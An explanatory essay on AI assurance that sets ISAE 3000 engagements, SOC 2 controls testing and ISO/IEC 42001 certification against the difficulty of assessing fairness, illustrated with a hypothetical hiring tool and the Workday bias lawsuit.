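# What AI assurance can and cannot assess: controls and oversight, system performance, and moral judgment

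## What an AI assurance engagement is and what it needs

AI assurance is the practice of examining an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting a conclusion that other people can rely on. Regulators, investors, insurers, companies that buy AI systems and some of the people the systems affect want such conclusions. The practice takes its form from accounting, where an outside auditor examines a company's accounts so that shareholders and lenders need not take management's word for them. AI assessors examine newer and less settled subjects: a model's test results, the rules a company follows when it changes the model, or the decisions the system produces.

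People who commission AI assurance ask three different questions. Are the controls on the system, including human oversight, in place and working? Does the system meet performance criteria set in advance? Are its outputs morally right, and not merely consistent with a stated norm? The word "assurance" covers attempts to answer all three, but a good answer to one does not answer the others.

Suppose a software vendor sells an employer a program that scores and ranks job applications, and a recruiter interviews the applicants near the top. The vendor claims that a manager approves every model change, that the program ranks at least 90% of test cases correctly, and that it is fair. An assessor could check the claim about approvals by pulling records, and the claim about ranking by running the program. It is much less obvious what the assessor should do about the fairness claim, because of what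 an assurance engagement requires.

### The parts of an engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes standards for accountants, has a general standard, ISAE 3000, for examining anything other than past financial results. National bodies publish it for their own members. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) reproduces it, and the Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000 (July 2020)* (2020) adopts the text for Britain with local additions. The standard's examples are sustainability reports, compliance with a law and value for money, but its terms are general enough to fit a hiring tool.

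An engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the vendor, answers for the thing under examination. The assessor (the standard's word is "practitioner") gathers evidence and reaches the conclusion. The intended users use the report to make decisions, as the employer does when it decides whether to buy. The engagement also needs a party to commission it and a party to measure the subject matter against the criteria, and the vendor can do both. The assessor cannot be the responsible party, the commissioning party or an intended user. The responsible party cannot be the only intended user, so a vendor that examines its tool only for its own benefit does not give anyone else assurance.

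Job applicants have the most at stake, but they might not count as intended users of the report. When a report may reach many readers with a broad range of interests, the standard lets the assessor limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests. An employer or a regulator would normally be included. Whether applicants are included matters because the test of a good criterion refers to what the intended users need.

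The standard distinguishes the subject matter, which is what the assessor examines, from the information produced by measuring it. If the subject matter is how the tool ranks applicants, the information might be that it ranked 93% of test cases correctly. The assessor tries to find out whether that information contains a material misstatement, which is an error or omission large enough to affect the users' decisions. A subject matter qualifies only if people can identify it and measure it consistently.

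Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. For the approvals, it might be the change log, the approval records and an interview with the manager. For the ranking, it might be the test cases, the answer key and a rerun of the test. Such evidence is usually persuasive but seldom conclusive.

The assessor must give the conclusion in writing. If one matter is wrong and the rest is sound, the assessor qualifies the conclusion with an "except for". If the error affects the whole subject, the conclusion is adverse, and if a gap in the evidence affects the whole subject, the assessor disclaims any conclusion. An assessor who lets the vendor put a badge on its website must also make the written report readily available. This rule is useful for AI products because a badge does not show what the assessor examined, against which criteria and over what period.

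Before the work begins, the assessor must establish that the subject matter is appropriate, that the criteria are suitable and available to the intended users, that the assessor can expect to obtain the necessary evidence, and that the engagement has a rational purpose. If any of these preconditions is not met and the parties cannot fix that, the assessor must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the assessor may not claim in the report to have followed ISAE 3000.

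### Whose measurement, and how much confidence

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the assessor, often the vendor, measures the tool's performance, and the assessor checks the result. For example, the vendor's engineers run the tool on the test cases and declare a score of 93%. The assessor then checks how they chose the cases, recomputes the score and decides whether the declaration is fairly stated. In a direct engagement, the assessor obtains the tool, runs the cases and reports the score. A vendor cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation by later signing a statement that accepts responsibility for the figures. ISAE 3000 gives detailed requirements only for attestation, so an assessor in a direct engagement has to adapt them.

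The choice affects what the assessor finds. An assessor who checks management's claim starts from what management chose to claim, so an attestation that the tool scored 93% can be sound even if nobody has asked how the tool treats applicants with a gap in their careers. In a direct examination, the assessor can ask more questions, but only within the criteria the parties agreed.

The level of assurance is a separate choice. For *reasonable assurance*, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion, such as that the vendor's statement is fairly stated. For *limited assurance*, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is wrong. To give reasonable assurance on the vendor's approvals, the assessor might trace a sample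 of changes to their approval records and test whether the change log is complete. For limited assurance, the assessor might interview the manager, compare quarterly totals of changes and approvals, and ask about any mismatch.

Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is defined by a percentage. Limited assurance must be likely to raise the confidence of the report's users to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential, and it can range from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports may therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so the assessor has to summarise the procedures in enough detail for readers to understand the conclusion. Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because assessors test samples, controls have inherent limits, and much depends on judgment. A finding that controls worked last year does not show that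 they will work next year, when conditions may have changed or staff may have grown careless.

The level of assurance describes the assessor's confidence, not the quality of the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the leading AI companies, notes that an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

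Under ISAE 3000, an assessor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are also unsuitable for the other, so an assessor who lacks suitable criteria for the opinion that a hiring tool is fair cannot report instead that nothing suggested it was unfair.

### Suitable criteria, tried on three sentences

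Criteria are the benchmarks against which someone measures the subject matter. Without suitable ones, in the words of ISAE 3000, any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". Suitable criteria have five marks:

- *Relevance*: the resulting information helps the intended users to make decisions.
- *Completeness*: it omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
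- *Reliability*: different assessors who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- *Neutrality*: the resulting information is free from bias.
- *Understandability*: the intended users can understand it.

Different sets of criteria may suit the same subject and still give different results. In the standard's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases within three months.

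The statement "A manager approves every model change" passes with minor changes. It matters to an employer, which wants to know that the tool now ranking its applicants is the one it agreed to use. Two assessors with the same log and approval records should arrive at the same count, provided that the vendor has defined its terms, including whether retraining on new data counts as a change and whether an approval signed a week after release counts as approval. A vendor could make the statement true by defining "change" narrowly, which would be a failure of neutrality, but an assessor can see the definition and object to it. The statement also doesn't cover whether the manager looked at anything before approving, so an employer that cares about this needs a further criterion.

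The claim "It ranks at least 90% of test cases correctly" does not specify the test cases or the answer key that defines a correct ranking. If the key records whom past recruiters chose to interview, "correctly" means "as past recruiters would have done". A vendor can also raise the score by choosing easy cases. The claim can be true even if the tool fails an entire group. If 80 of 1,000 test cases are applicants over sixty, the tool could get all 80 wrong and everyone else right, and still score 92%. Once the parties have fixed the cases, the key and the measure, and have decided whether to require results for separate groups, different assessors can run the test and agree.

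"It is fair" is a relevant criterion but not a reliable one, so it does not pass. One assessor might compare the shares of men and women whom the tool puts forward, another might compare how often it rejects well-qualified members of each group, and another might ask whether sorting people by program is a decent way to treat them at all. Each could do careful work and they could still disagree. The criterion also does poorly on the remaining marks, because nobody can say whether it is complete before settling what fairness consists of, whoever settles that can tilt the result, and each reader of the report will understand the word in their own way. ISAE 3000 expressly excludes "vague descriptions of expectations" from suitable criteria.

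Shea Brown, who founded the AI audit firm BABL AI, uses the same example in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). Brown argues that an assessor cannot audit the claim that a system is fair, but can audit the claim that it selects people at balanced rates across demographic groups, within a set tolerance and under a named standard. The second claim can be audited because it covers less. ISAE 3000 permits an assessor to report on one aspect of a subject alone if suitable criteria exist for that aspect, though the assessor may need to make clear that the report does not cover the whole. An accurate title for such a report would mention selection rates and leave out the word "fair". People disagree about whether anyone could write suitable criteria for the part of fairness that is a moral judgment.

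### Who picks the criteria

Criteria may come from a law, a recognised body of experts that follows an open procedure, a trade group, a journal or a commercial product, or the parties may write them for a single engagement. Under ISAE 3000, criteria from a law or a recognised body are presumed suitable unless something indicates otherwise. Criteria that the parties write themselves get no such presumption, and they are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its intended users. According to Brown, most criteria in AI auditing today are written by the parties for a single engagement, so each assessor has to judge their suitability anew.

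The two main accounting bodies of North America, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and CPA Canada, published a joint report, *Closing the AI trust gap: The role of the CPA in AI assurance*. AICPA (2025) offers it on a page dated 5 June 2025, and CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced its release on 9 July. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the report identifies the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles to AI assurance and lists essentially the same five characteristics of suitable criteria. To address this lack, the report says that either the responsible party or the party that commissions the engagement may select the criteria, and that the commissioning party determines that they are appropriate for its purposes.

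This works well enough when an employer commissions the examination of a vendor's tool, because the party that relies on the report has approved the criteria. When the vendor commissions it, the vendor both selects the criteria and finds them appropriate. Under the joint report, the responsible party also determines the period of coverage, perhaps six months or a year. The assessor must still test the criteria against the five marks, so the vendor's choice is not final. But neutrality is hard to judge from outside. A vendor that knows its tool does well on selection rates and badly on wrongful rejections can propose selection rates, and the proposal will not look suspicious because selection rates are a respectable measure.

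Under ISAE 3000, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users selected the criteria or helped to select them. The standard also says that the assessor should consider who chose the criteria and how much scope for bias there is in applying them. A large employer can insist on a say in the criteria, but applicants need a law or a regulator to do it for them. *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Sibayan, 2025) reports the joint paper's conclusion that accountants should be active in developing criteria for AI. Their experience is a good reason to involve them, though they would be helping to define a service they hope to sell.

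### Audit, assurance, evaluation, testing and certification

Five terms for this work have different meanings. Testing means giving a system cases and recording its outputs. Evaluation is broader and includes judging the results against a benchmark. Anyone can do it, including the developer. Assurance adds an independent assessor who weighs that evidence against suitable criteria and issues a conclusion for others to rely on. Certification ends in a certificate that a product or an organisation meets a standard. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not how any particular system performs. In accounting, an audit is a reasonable-assurance examination of financial statements, but in AI the term is used more loosely.

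Few writers observe these distinctions. *AI assessments* (2025), which the accounting firm EY produced with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), notes that policy texts sometimes use "assurance", "audit", "benchmark testing", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably, and that some people call any outside evaluation of AI an audit, including investigative journalism. The paper uses "assessment" for all of these. *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes an ICAEW conference at which Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute said that AI assurance has no fixed definition. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution said that his organisation prefers "conformity assessment", which it divides into testing for products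 and certification for organisations. Accreditation is a further check, in which a body such as the UK Accreditation Service examines the testers and certifiers.

The AICPA and CPA Canada complain that consultancies and internal audit teams sell "assurance" without necessarily following the professional standards that bind accountants. Official schemes also differ in what they examine. EY and its partners compare New York City's Local Law 144 with the conformity assessment in the European Union's AI Act. The New York law requires an independent party to carry out a "bias audit" of automated hiring tools by calculating selection or scoring rates for demographic groups. The EU assessment examines a provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and many providers may carry it out themselves. Two hiring tools could therefore each have a favourable official assessment based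 on different things. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observe a similar split among existing resources for evaluating AI, few of which address both the process of developing and deploying a system and the outcomes it produces.

### Where published schemes put fairness

One way to divide the field is into controls, performance and ethics. Practitioners have published other divisions, which differ in where they put fairness.

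EY, ACCA and IFAC distinguish governance assessments, which look at a company's policies, processes and staff; conformity assessments, which compare a system with laws, regulations and standards; and performance assessments, which measure how well it carries out its core functions. They place non-discrimination under performance, with accuracy and reliability. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, since an assessment of a company against ISO/IEC 42001 concerns both governance and conformity. Fairness can also fall into two categories, since the calculations under Local Law 144 measure a system's results and satisfy a legal duty. The scheme has no category for ethics. Marie-Laure Delarue of EY writes in her foreword that an assessment can determine whether a company manages its AI in line with "ethical standards", which makes ethics a matter of conformity with a document. Lee White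 of IFAC writes in his that technology cannot ask "is this right?", whereas accountants are used to stepping back and thinking critically. But the scheme has no place for an accountant to report the answer to that question.

*What Can You Actually Assure in AI?*, by the assurance firm Resaro, divides assurance into three layers according to what is examined: the management system of the organisation that uses the AI, the technical solution, and the impact on real people. A good result in one layer does not make up for a poor one in another. For example, a well-run employer may deploy a tool built on biased data, and an employer with a sound tool may give rejected applicants no way to complain. Resaro's *The Full Inventory* splits fairness between two of the layers. The technical layer covers whether the training and evaluation data represent the relevant subgroups, while the impact layer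 covers whether monitoring after deployment detects unfairness to people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women. The impact layer also includes human oversight, which many auditors would expect to find among the controls, and what sounds like a moral question, whether organisations handle the effects of AI "responsibly". The evidence Resaro lists for this layer, including complaint logs, records of operators overriding the system and worker surveys, would show an assessor what happened but not whether it was right.

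Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, works with three "orders". Its chief executive, Emre Kazim, described them at the conference that ICAEW reports. The first order is technical. The second covers controls, documentation and lines of responsibility. In the third, the company using the AI considers its appetite for risk and asks, "Do we really want to do this?" Fairness seems to belong to the first order, because the *Holistic AI* entry on the British government's website lists bias as a technical risk, along with robustness, privacy, efficacy and explainability. The third-order question comes closer than anything in the other two schemes to asking whether a use of AI is right. But the company's own management answers it as a business decision, so an applicant or a regulator could not rely on the answer as a conclusion.

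The schemes differ on where oversight belongs and how many places fairness appears in, but they all treat fairness as something to measure. None of them makes an independent assessor responsible for judging whether the tool's decisions are morally right.

### A framework without its content

Brown thinks much of the argument over how to structure AI assurance is unnecessary, because accountants settled long ago how an assessor should stay independent, what evidence an opinion needs and what a report must contain. ISAE 3000 applies all of this to subjects outside finance. On this view, AI assurance lacks suitable criteria for technical claims about how systems behave.

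The main evidence comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the large accounting firms coped with the procedural requirements, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved. Hardly any criteria existed for that behaviour, so each firm had to develop its own from the text of the law. Brown sees the same need for criteria in Virginia, where legislators in April 2026 directed a state commission to study whether independent bodies could verify AI systems, including whether measurable metrics of risk are available.

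BABL AI carries out audits under ISAE 3000 and lobbied the Commission to adopt it, so Brown has an interest in saying the framework held up well. That makes Brown's admission that firms lacked criteria more persuasive. The lack of criteria may also be a more serious problem than Brown allows, because ISAE 3000 makes suitable criteria a precondition of the engagement, and an assessor without them should normally decline. The platform auditors went ahead because a law required the audits. If each firm wrote its own test of what was good enough, two firms might have reached different conclusions about the same platform, and an outsider could not have told whether a conclusion reflected the platform or the firm's test.

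Brown names two further gaps: guidance on applying assurance concepts to systems whose outputs vary, and assessors who combine assurance skills with technical ones. The guidance is hard to write because a hiring tool built on a language model may score the same application differently on two runs, whereas a balance sheet stays the same each time it is read. Brown thinks it is possible to determine how many runs make a sufficient sample and how much variation amounts to a material misstatement, but that nobody has settled either question yet. The AICPA and CPA Canada add that a system may adapt after the assessor has tested it, which makes the evidence out of date.

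Environmental auditing and cybersecurity assurance went through a similar stage, and Brown expects AI to follow them. That is reasonable for the vendor's approvals and its 90% figure, since engineers, accountants and employers can draft definitions and thresholds and improve them with use. Fairness is different to the extent that people disagree about what it requires. If a committee publishes one meaning as a standard, assessors can apply it consistently, but people who hold another view of fairness will have no more reason than before to accept the result.

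## Whether controls exist, are well designed and operate

Assessors have long experience with claims like the vendor's first one, that a manager approves every model change. The claim describes a control, which is a rule, process or technical safeguard meant to prevent or catch a failure. Suppose the vendor tightens this control so that no model change goes live without a recorded bias test and a manager's sign-off. An assessor can find out whether the control exists, whether it would work if staff followed it, and whether they followed it all year. Each finding needs its own evidence, and a vendor can pass one check and fail the next.

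### Existence

A written policy doesn't show whether anyone follows it, so the assessor picks a recent change and traces it from the engineer's request to the release. Auditors call this a walkthrough. The assessor asks for the output of the bias test, the manager's approval and the release record, and has the people who did each step show how they did it. Interviews alone are weak evidence because a manager who knows the policy can describe it well without ever having applied it.

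If a policy requires testing but engineers release changes without it, the control is documented but not in place. A successful walkthrough shows that the control was in place for one change on one date. The control might still be poorly designed, and staff might have ignored it in all the other months.

### Design

Whether a control is well designed depends on its purpose. Suppose this one is meant to stop the vendor from releasing a version that puts forward far fewer applicants from one group than from another. The rule then has a design flaw, because it requires a test and a signature but does not require the model to pass. A manager could see a bad result, sign the form and release the model without breaking the rule.

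Other weaknesses are harder to find. The definition of "model change" may cover retraining but leave out a new prompt, a new cut-off score, or another company's update to the underlying language model. The test data may include too few applicants over sixty for the test to detect a problem affecting that group. The engineer who built a change may also test it. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, a summary of guidance that the AICPA issued in 2022, stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. Engineers may also have to remember not to release unsigned changes because the release software does not block them.

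To judge whether a control is well designed, the assessor examines the written procedure, the specification of the bias test and the list of people who have permission to release. The assessor can also try to release a change that nobody has signed in a copy of the system. A year of records would not help at this stage, because even flawless records would not show that the control is well designed.

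A better rule would allow a change to the model, the prompt or the cut-off to go live only if an engineer who did not build it has run the specified test, the result is within a stated limit, and a manager from outside the team has signed off. The assessor can judge whether the vendor would enforce that limit, but an examination of controls normally takes the limit as given and does not assess whether it is fair.

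### Operation

To test whether the control operated all year, the assessor first needs a complete list of the year's changes. The vendor's change log may be incomplete, because an engineer who skipped the bias test may well have skipped the log too. The assessor therefore compares the log with the release records that the live system generates automatically, and investigates any release missing from the log.

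Suppose the list contains 140 changes and the assessor draws 25 at random. For each one, the assessor checks that the bias test was run before the release and on the version of the model that went live, that the tester did not help build the change, and that the right manager signed in time.

A *deviation* is any case in which the control did not operate as designed. Examples include a missing test record, a signature dated two days after the release (even if the change turned out to be harmless), and a test of version 4.1 followed by the release of version 4.2. If a model fails the test and the manager blocks it, there is no deviation, because the control operated as designed. There is also no deviation if a changed model passes the test, is signed off and then ranks older applicants badly in use. An assessor who examines only the control might never learn about those rankings.

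A sample can miss every failure of a control, and the assessor can calculate the chance of this for a given number of failures. If staff released seven of the 140 changes without a test, a random sample of 25 would miss all seven about 24% of the time. If they released fourteen without a test, the chance of missing them all falls to about 5%. Where software enforces the rule, the assessor can instead test the software and check that nobody altered its settings during the year.

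An assessor who finds a deviation asks what caused it, may enlarge the sample, and looks for another control that would have caught the same failure. A late signature in a week when the manager was ill is less serious than an engineer regularly overriding the release software, though each might appear in the sample as a single deviation. If the vendor released no changes all year, the control never had to operate, and the assessor should report that rather than a pass.

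### SOC 2 reports

An employer is most likely to see the results of such tests in a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations that the AICPA established in 2011. In these examinations, certified public accountants (CPAs) evaluate the controls that a service company, such as a cloud provider or payroll processor, keeps over its customers' data, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in the magazine's April 2026 podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. In ISAE 3000, this level is called reasonable assurance.

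According to Mondaq, a Type 1 report addresses whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report addresses whether they operated effectively. Type 1 covers a single date and Type 2 covers a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and their results, so an employer can see any deviations even when the auditor's opinion is favourable. For the bias-test rule, a Type 1 report could confirm that the vendor had put a workable control in place, but only a Type 2 report could confirm that staff followed it.

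The AICPA publishes the SOC 2 criteria, but each company designs its own controls to meet them. In *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, Fitzgerald (2026) explains this to customers of Secureframe, which sells software for SOC 2 preparation. The current criteria date from 2017 and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company adds other categories according to what it has promised its customers. There are 61 criteria, 33 of them under security. Each criterion has "points of focus", which describe features that an auditor may consider. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company does not need a control for every point of focus, as long as its controls materially meet the criteria.

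Because of this freedom, the hiring tool's vendor could meet the current change-management criterion with a control under which a manager approves each change after checking that the software still runs. The auditor would then have little reason to ask about bias, although KPMG includes bias and model reliability among the AI risks that a company and its auditor may need to consider in a SOC examination. If the vendor lists the bias test among its controls, the auditor will test it like any other control. Even then, a clean Type 2 report would not show whether the tool ranks applicants accurately, whether the limit in the bias test is sensible, or what employers do with the scores.

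### The AICPA's proposed criteria

On 28 October 2026, the AICPA asked for comments on a revision of the SOC 2 criteria, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft adds points of focus on AI. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists their topics as AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data, and risks from automated decision-making. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, and auditors may adopt them earlier.

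According to Fitzgerald, the draft would cut the criteria from 61 to 50, mostly by merging those under security. Change management would grow from one criterion to three, which Fitzgerald reads as a sign of more specific expectations about how companies authorise, test and approve changes. A new point of focus on vendor management covers AI models and programming interfaces from other companies, which would give an auditor a clearer reason to ask about the language model used in a hiring tool. By one count that Fitzgerald cites, AI appears in 17 of the 50 proposed criteria.

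But it appears only in points of focus. The draft has no separate AI category or AI criterion, and companies do not have to satisfy each point of focus. According to the draft, guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still in preparation. A vendor could therefore meet the proposed criteria without a bias test, although an auditor who follows the point on automated decision-making would at least ask whether the vendor had considered the risk. The auditor would use the answer in an opinion on the vendor's controls, but would not give an opinion on the decisions themselves.

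The AICPA has also proposed updating its criteria for describing the system in a SOC 2 report (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). An employer relies on that description to learn which products the auditor examined. All of this may still change, as Varner (2026), of the audit firm Schellman, warned clients in November. The AICPA is also piloting a separate assurance offering for AI systems and agents. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA developed it with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind the AIUC-1 standard.

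### Clean reports after different tests

Since companies choose their categories and design their controls, two AI companies can both hold clean SOC 2 reports after their auditors tested different things. One hiring vendor might have a report on security alone, for which the auditor tested passwords, backups and approvals. Its competitor might add processing integrity and have the auditor test whether it checks every release for bias, yet both could tell employers that they have a clean SOC 2 report. Loosely worded controls make such reports even harder to compare. The accounting firm AAFCPAs cautions in *SOC Reports* (2026) that controls written too broadly may be easy to pass but provide little assurance. For example, it would be hard to fail a control that reads "management reviews model changes as appropriate".

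Pawlicki accepts that the engagements differ and says this is why SOC 2 is not a certification. A badge would imply that every company had done the same things, and "that's not true". Pawlicki says the useful part is the report, which describes the controls and gives the CPA's opinion of them. That is a fair answer for a large employer whose staff can read the report closely, but it helps job applicants less. Companies may give a SOC 2 report only to specified parties who know enough about the system to understand it, so an applicant will usually hear that the report was clean but never see what the auditor tested.

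The AICPA has also warned that some reports are too much alike. Dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations. They are not CPA firms and cannot sign the reports, so some have built networks of accounting firms that do. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman and a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that a reader could compare any five reports from such a source and find them identical, each "with a different client logo on it". The article adds that a rushed examination may lean too heavily on inquiry, in which the auditor takes the client's word. For the bias-test rule, that would mean asking the manager whether the tests took place and accepting the answer.

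Pawlicki also describes vendors that allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports for a CPA who did no work on the engagement. The allegations concern only part of the market, and Pawlicki thinks most companies hire credible firms. Another Journal of Accountancy article explains that an auditor's contract with a tool provider can threaten the auditor's independence if it limits their power to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or communicate deficiencies.

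O'Brien's account deserves some scepticism because O'Brien's employer competes with the cheap, high-volume firms. The tool vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and a contributor to Accounting Today argues that auditors who avoid the tools to preserve the work's reputation for being "hard" miss a chance to offer more than paperwork. Speed alone doesn't prove that the work is poor, either. Secureframe advertises that it can make a customer "SOC 2 compliant in weeks, not months", which may only mean that the customer gathers its documents faster. The Journal's article points out, however, that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance".

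The AICPA's instructions to its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, are better evidence that the problem is real. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA told reviewers in May 2026 that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see signs of elevated risk, they may select several engagements, often about five from different partners, and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. If a firm did not design its engagements around each client's risks, and the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are all the same, the engagements are "nonconforming", meaning the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects.

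The AICPA could make reports easier to compare by prescribing one list of controls for every AI company, but a fixed list would also make templates easier to write. A vendor of hiring software and a maker of medical software face different risks, so their reports should differ. An employer needs to know whether a difference reflects those risks or the vendor's wish to leave something out, so it has to read the list of controls with its own concerns in mind.

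### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as quoted by the HR and hiring software company Workday, specifies requirements for "establishing, implementing, maintaining, and continually improving" an AI management system. An organisation following the standard decides which of its activities the system covers. It assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and compares its controls with the 38 in an annex to the standard, giving reasons for any it leaves out. It must also conduct internal audits and have senior management review the results.

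A certification firm then examines the system, usually in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready, then check whether people work as the documents describe. The certificate normally runs for three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the hiring vendor had identified biased rankings as a risk, chosen a way to deal with it and checked whether that works. The auditor might look at the bias-test records for a few releases as evidence. Unlike a Type 2 report, however, a certificate includes no opinion on whether the rule operated throughout a stated period and no list of tests and results. It also does not mean that the tool is free of bias. A vendor could discover that its tool ranks older applicants too low, enter this in its risk register, assign someone to fix it and set a deadline of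 next spring. An auditor might conclude that the management system was working properly, even though the tool would keep ranking older applicants too low until spring.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to certification firms. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, with requirements specific to AI, including rules on auditors' competence. An accreditation body can use it to check whether a firm is fit to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. That check gives an employer some reason to trust the certificate, but it adds no new evidence about the vendor. The accreditation body examines the certification firm, which examines the vendor's management system, and it is possible that neither has examined any rankings.

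### From sound controls to good outputs

Buyers want good outputs, and it is tempting to treat a favourable report on controls as evidence of them. The inference "the controls are sound, so the outputs are good" needs five premises:

1. The controls cover the important ways in which the outputs could go wrong.
2. Each control would prevent or catch its failure if staff carried it out.
3. Staff did carry the controls out, for this system and over this period.
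4. The tests inside the controls measure what makes an output good.
5. The tool's real use resembles the conditions of those tests.

A SOC 2 Type 2 examination gives good evidence for the second and third premises. It supports the first only to the extent that the criteria and the company's chosen controls cover it. The last two premises concern how a bias test relates to the world, and an auditor can give a clean opinion on the control without examining either.

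The fifth can fail even when every control works. Suppose the vendor tests for bias assuming that employers will interview everyone who scores above 50. At that cutoff, the tool puts forward 60% of younger applicants and 54% of older ones, which is within the vendor's limit. One employer gets too many applications to handle and raises the cutoff to 80, where the tool puts forward 10% of younger applicants and 5% of older ones, half the rate. The vendor tested every change, the manager signed every form, and an auditor would find no deviation. A recruiter might notice the pattern, but human review is also a control, and someone would have to test it.

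Sound controls are still useful because, other things being equal, a vendor that tests each release for bias is more likely to catch a biased model than one that never tests. The size of that advantage depends on the test, and a favourable opinion on the controls does not measure it. Nor do poor controls prove that a model is bad, since a vendor with sloppy records may have a good one.

An auditor might answer that this asks too much. Auditors have always examined the process and a sample of transactions rather than every transaction, and investors still find their opinions useful. Pawlicki appeals to the same record in comparing SOC 2 with the financial audit. The answer is right about sampling, and nobody should dismiss an opinion on the bias-test rule because the auditor looked at 25 of 140 changes.

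Financial audits and SOC 2 examinations differ in what the auditor gives an opinion on. A financial auditor examines controls to help form an opinion on the accounts, which are the output. International auditing standards also require some direct testing of every material balance, however good the controls appear, such as asking a company's customers to confirm what they owe. A SOC 2 auditor gives no opinion on the hiring tool's rankings and need not test them. To assess the tool as a financial auditor assesses accounts, an assessor would have to check a sample of the rankings against criteria for a correct ranking, set in advance.

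### Workday

Workday, which has been sued over its hiring software, announced on 12 June 2025 that it had gained what it called two third-party "accreditations" for its AI governance programme (Workday, 2025). One is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued by Schellman. The other is an independent attestation from Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, that the programme aligns with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Workday contributed technical expertise while NIST was developing the framework, so it helped to shape the benchmark it was later evaluated against, though that does not make the evaluation unsound. It was also NIST's first case study of a company adopting the framework.

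In the same post, Workday writes that the evaluations "validate our commitment to the highest standards of responsible AI, including fairness testing". Taken literally, this is about right, because an assessor of a governance programme can confirm that a company has committed to fairness testing and has a process for it. Workday also writes that the assessors agree it is a leader in responsible AI governance, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework contains a method for ranking companies.

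Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* that Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. The claims also include violations of California employment law, according to Sunil's *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (2026).

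Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that a federal judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. A ruling on a motion to dismiss decides whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true, so it is not a finding that the software is biased. Workday also argued that month that California's civil rights laws did not apply, and the judge called this "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

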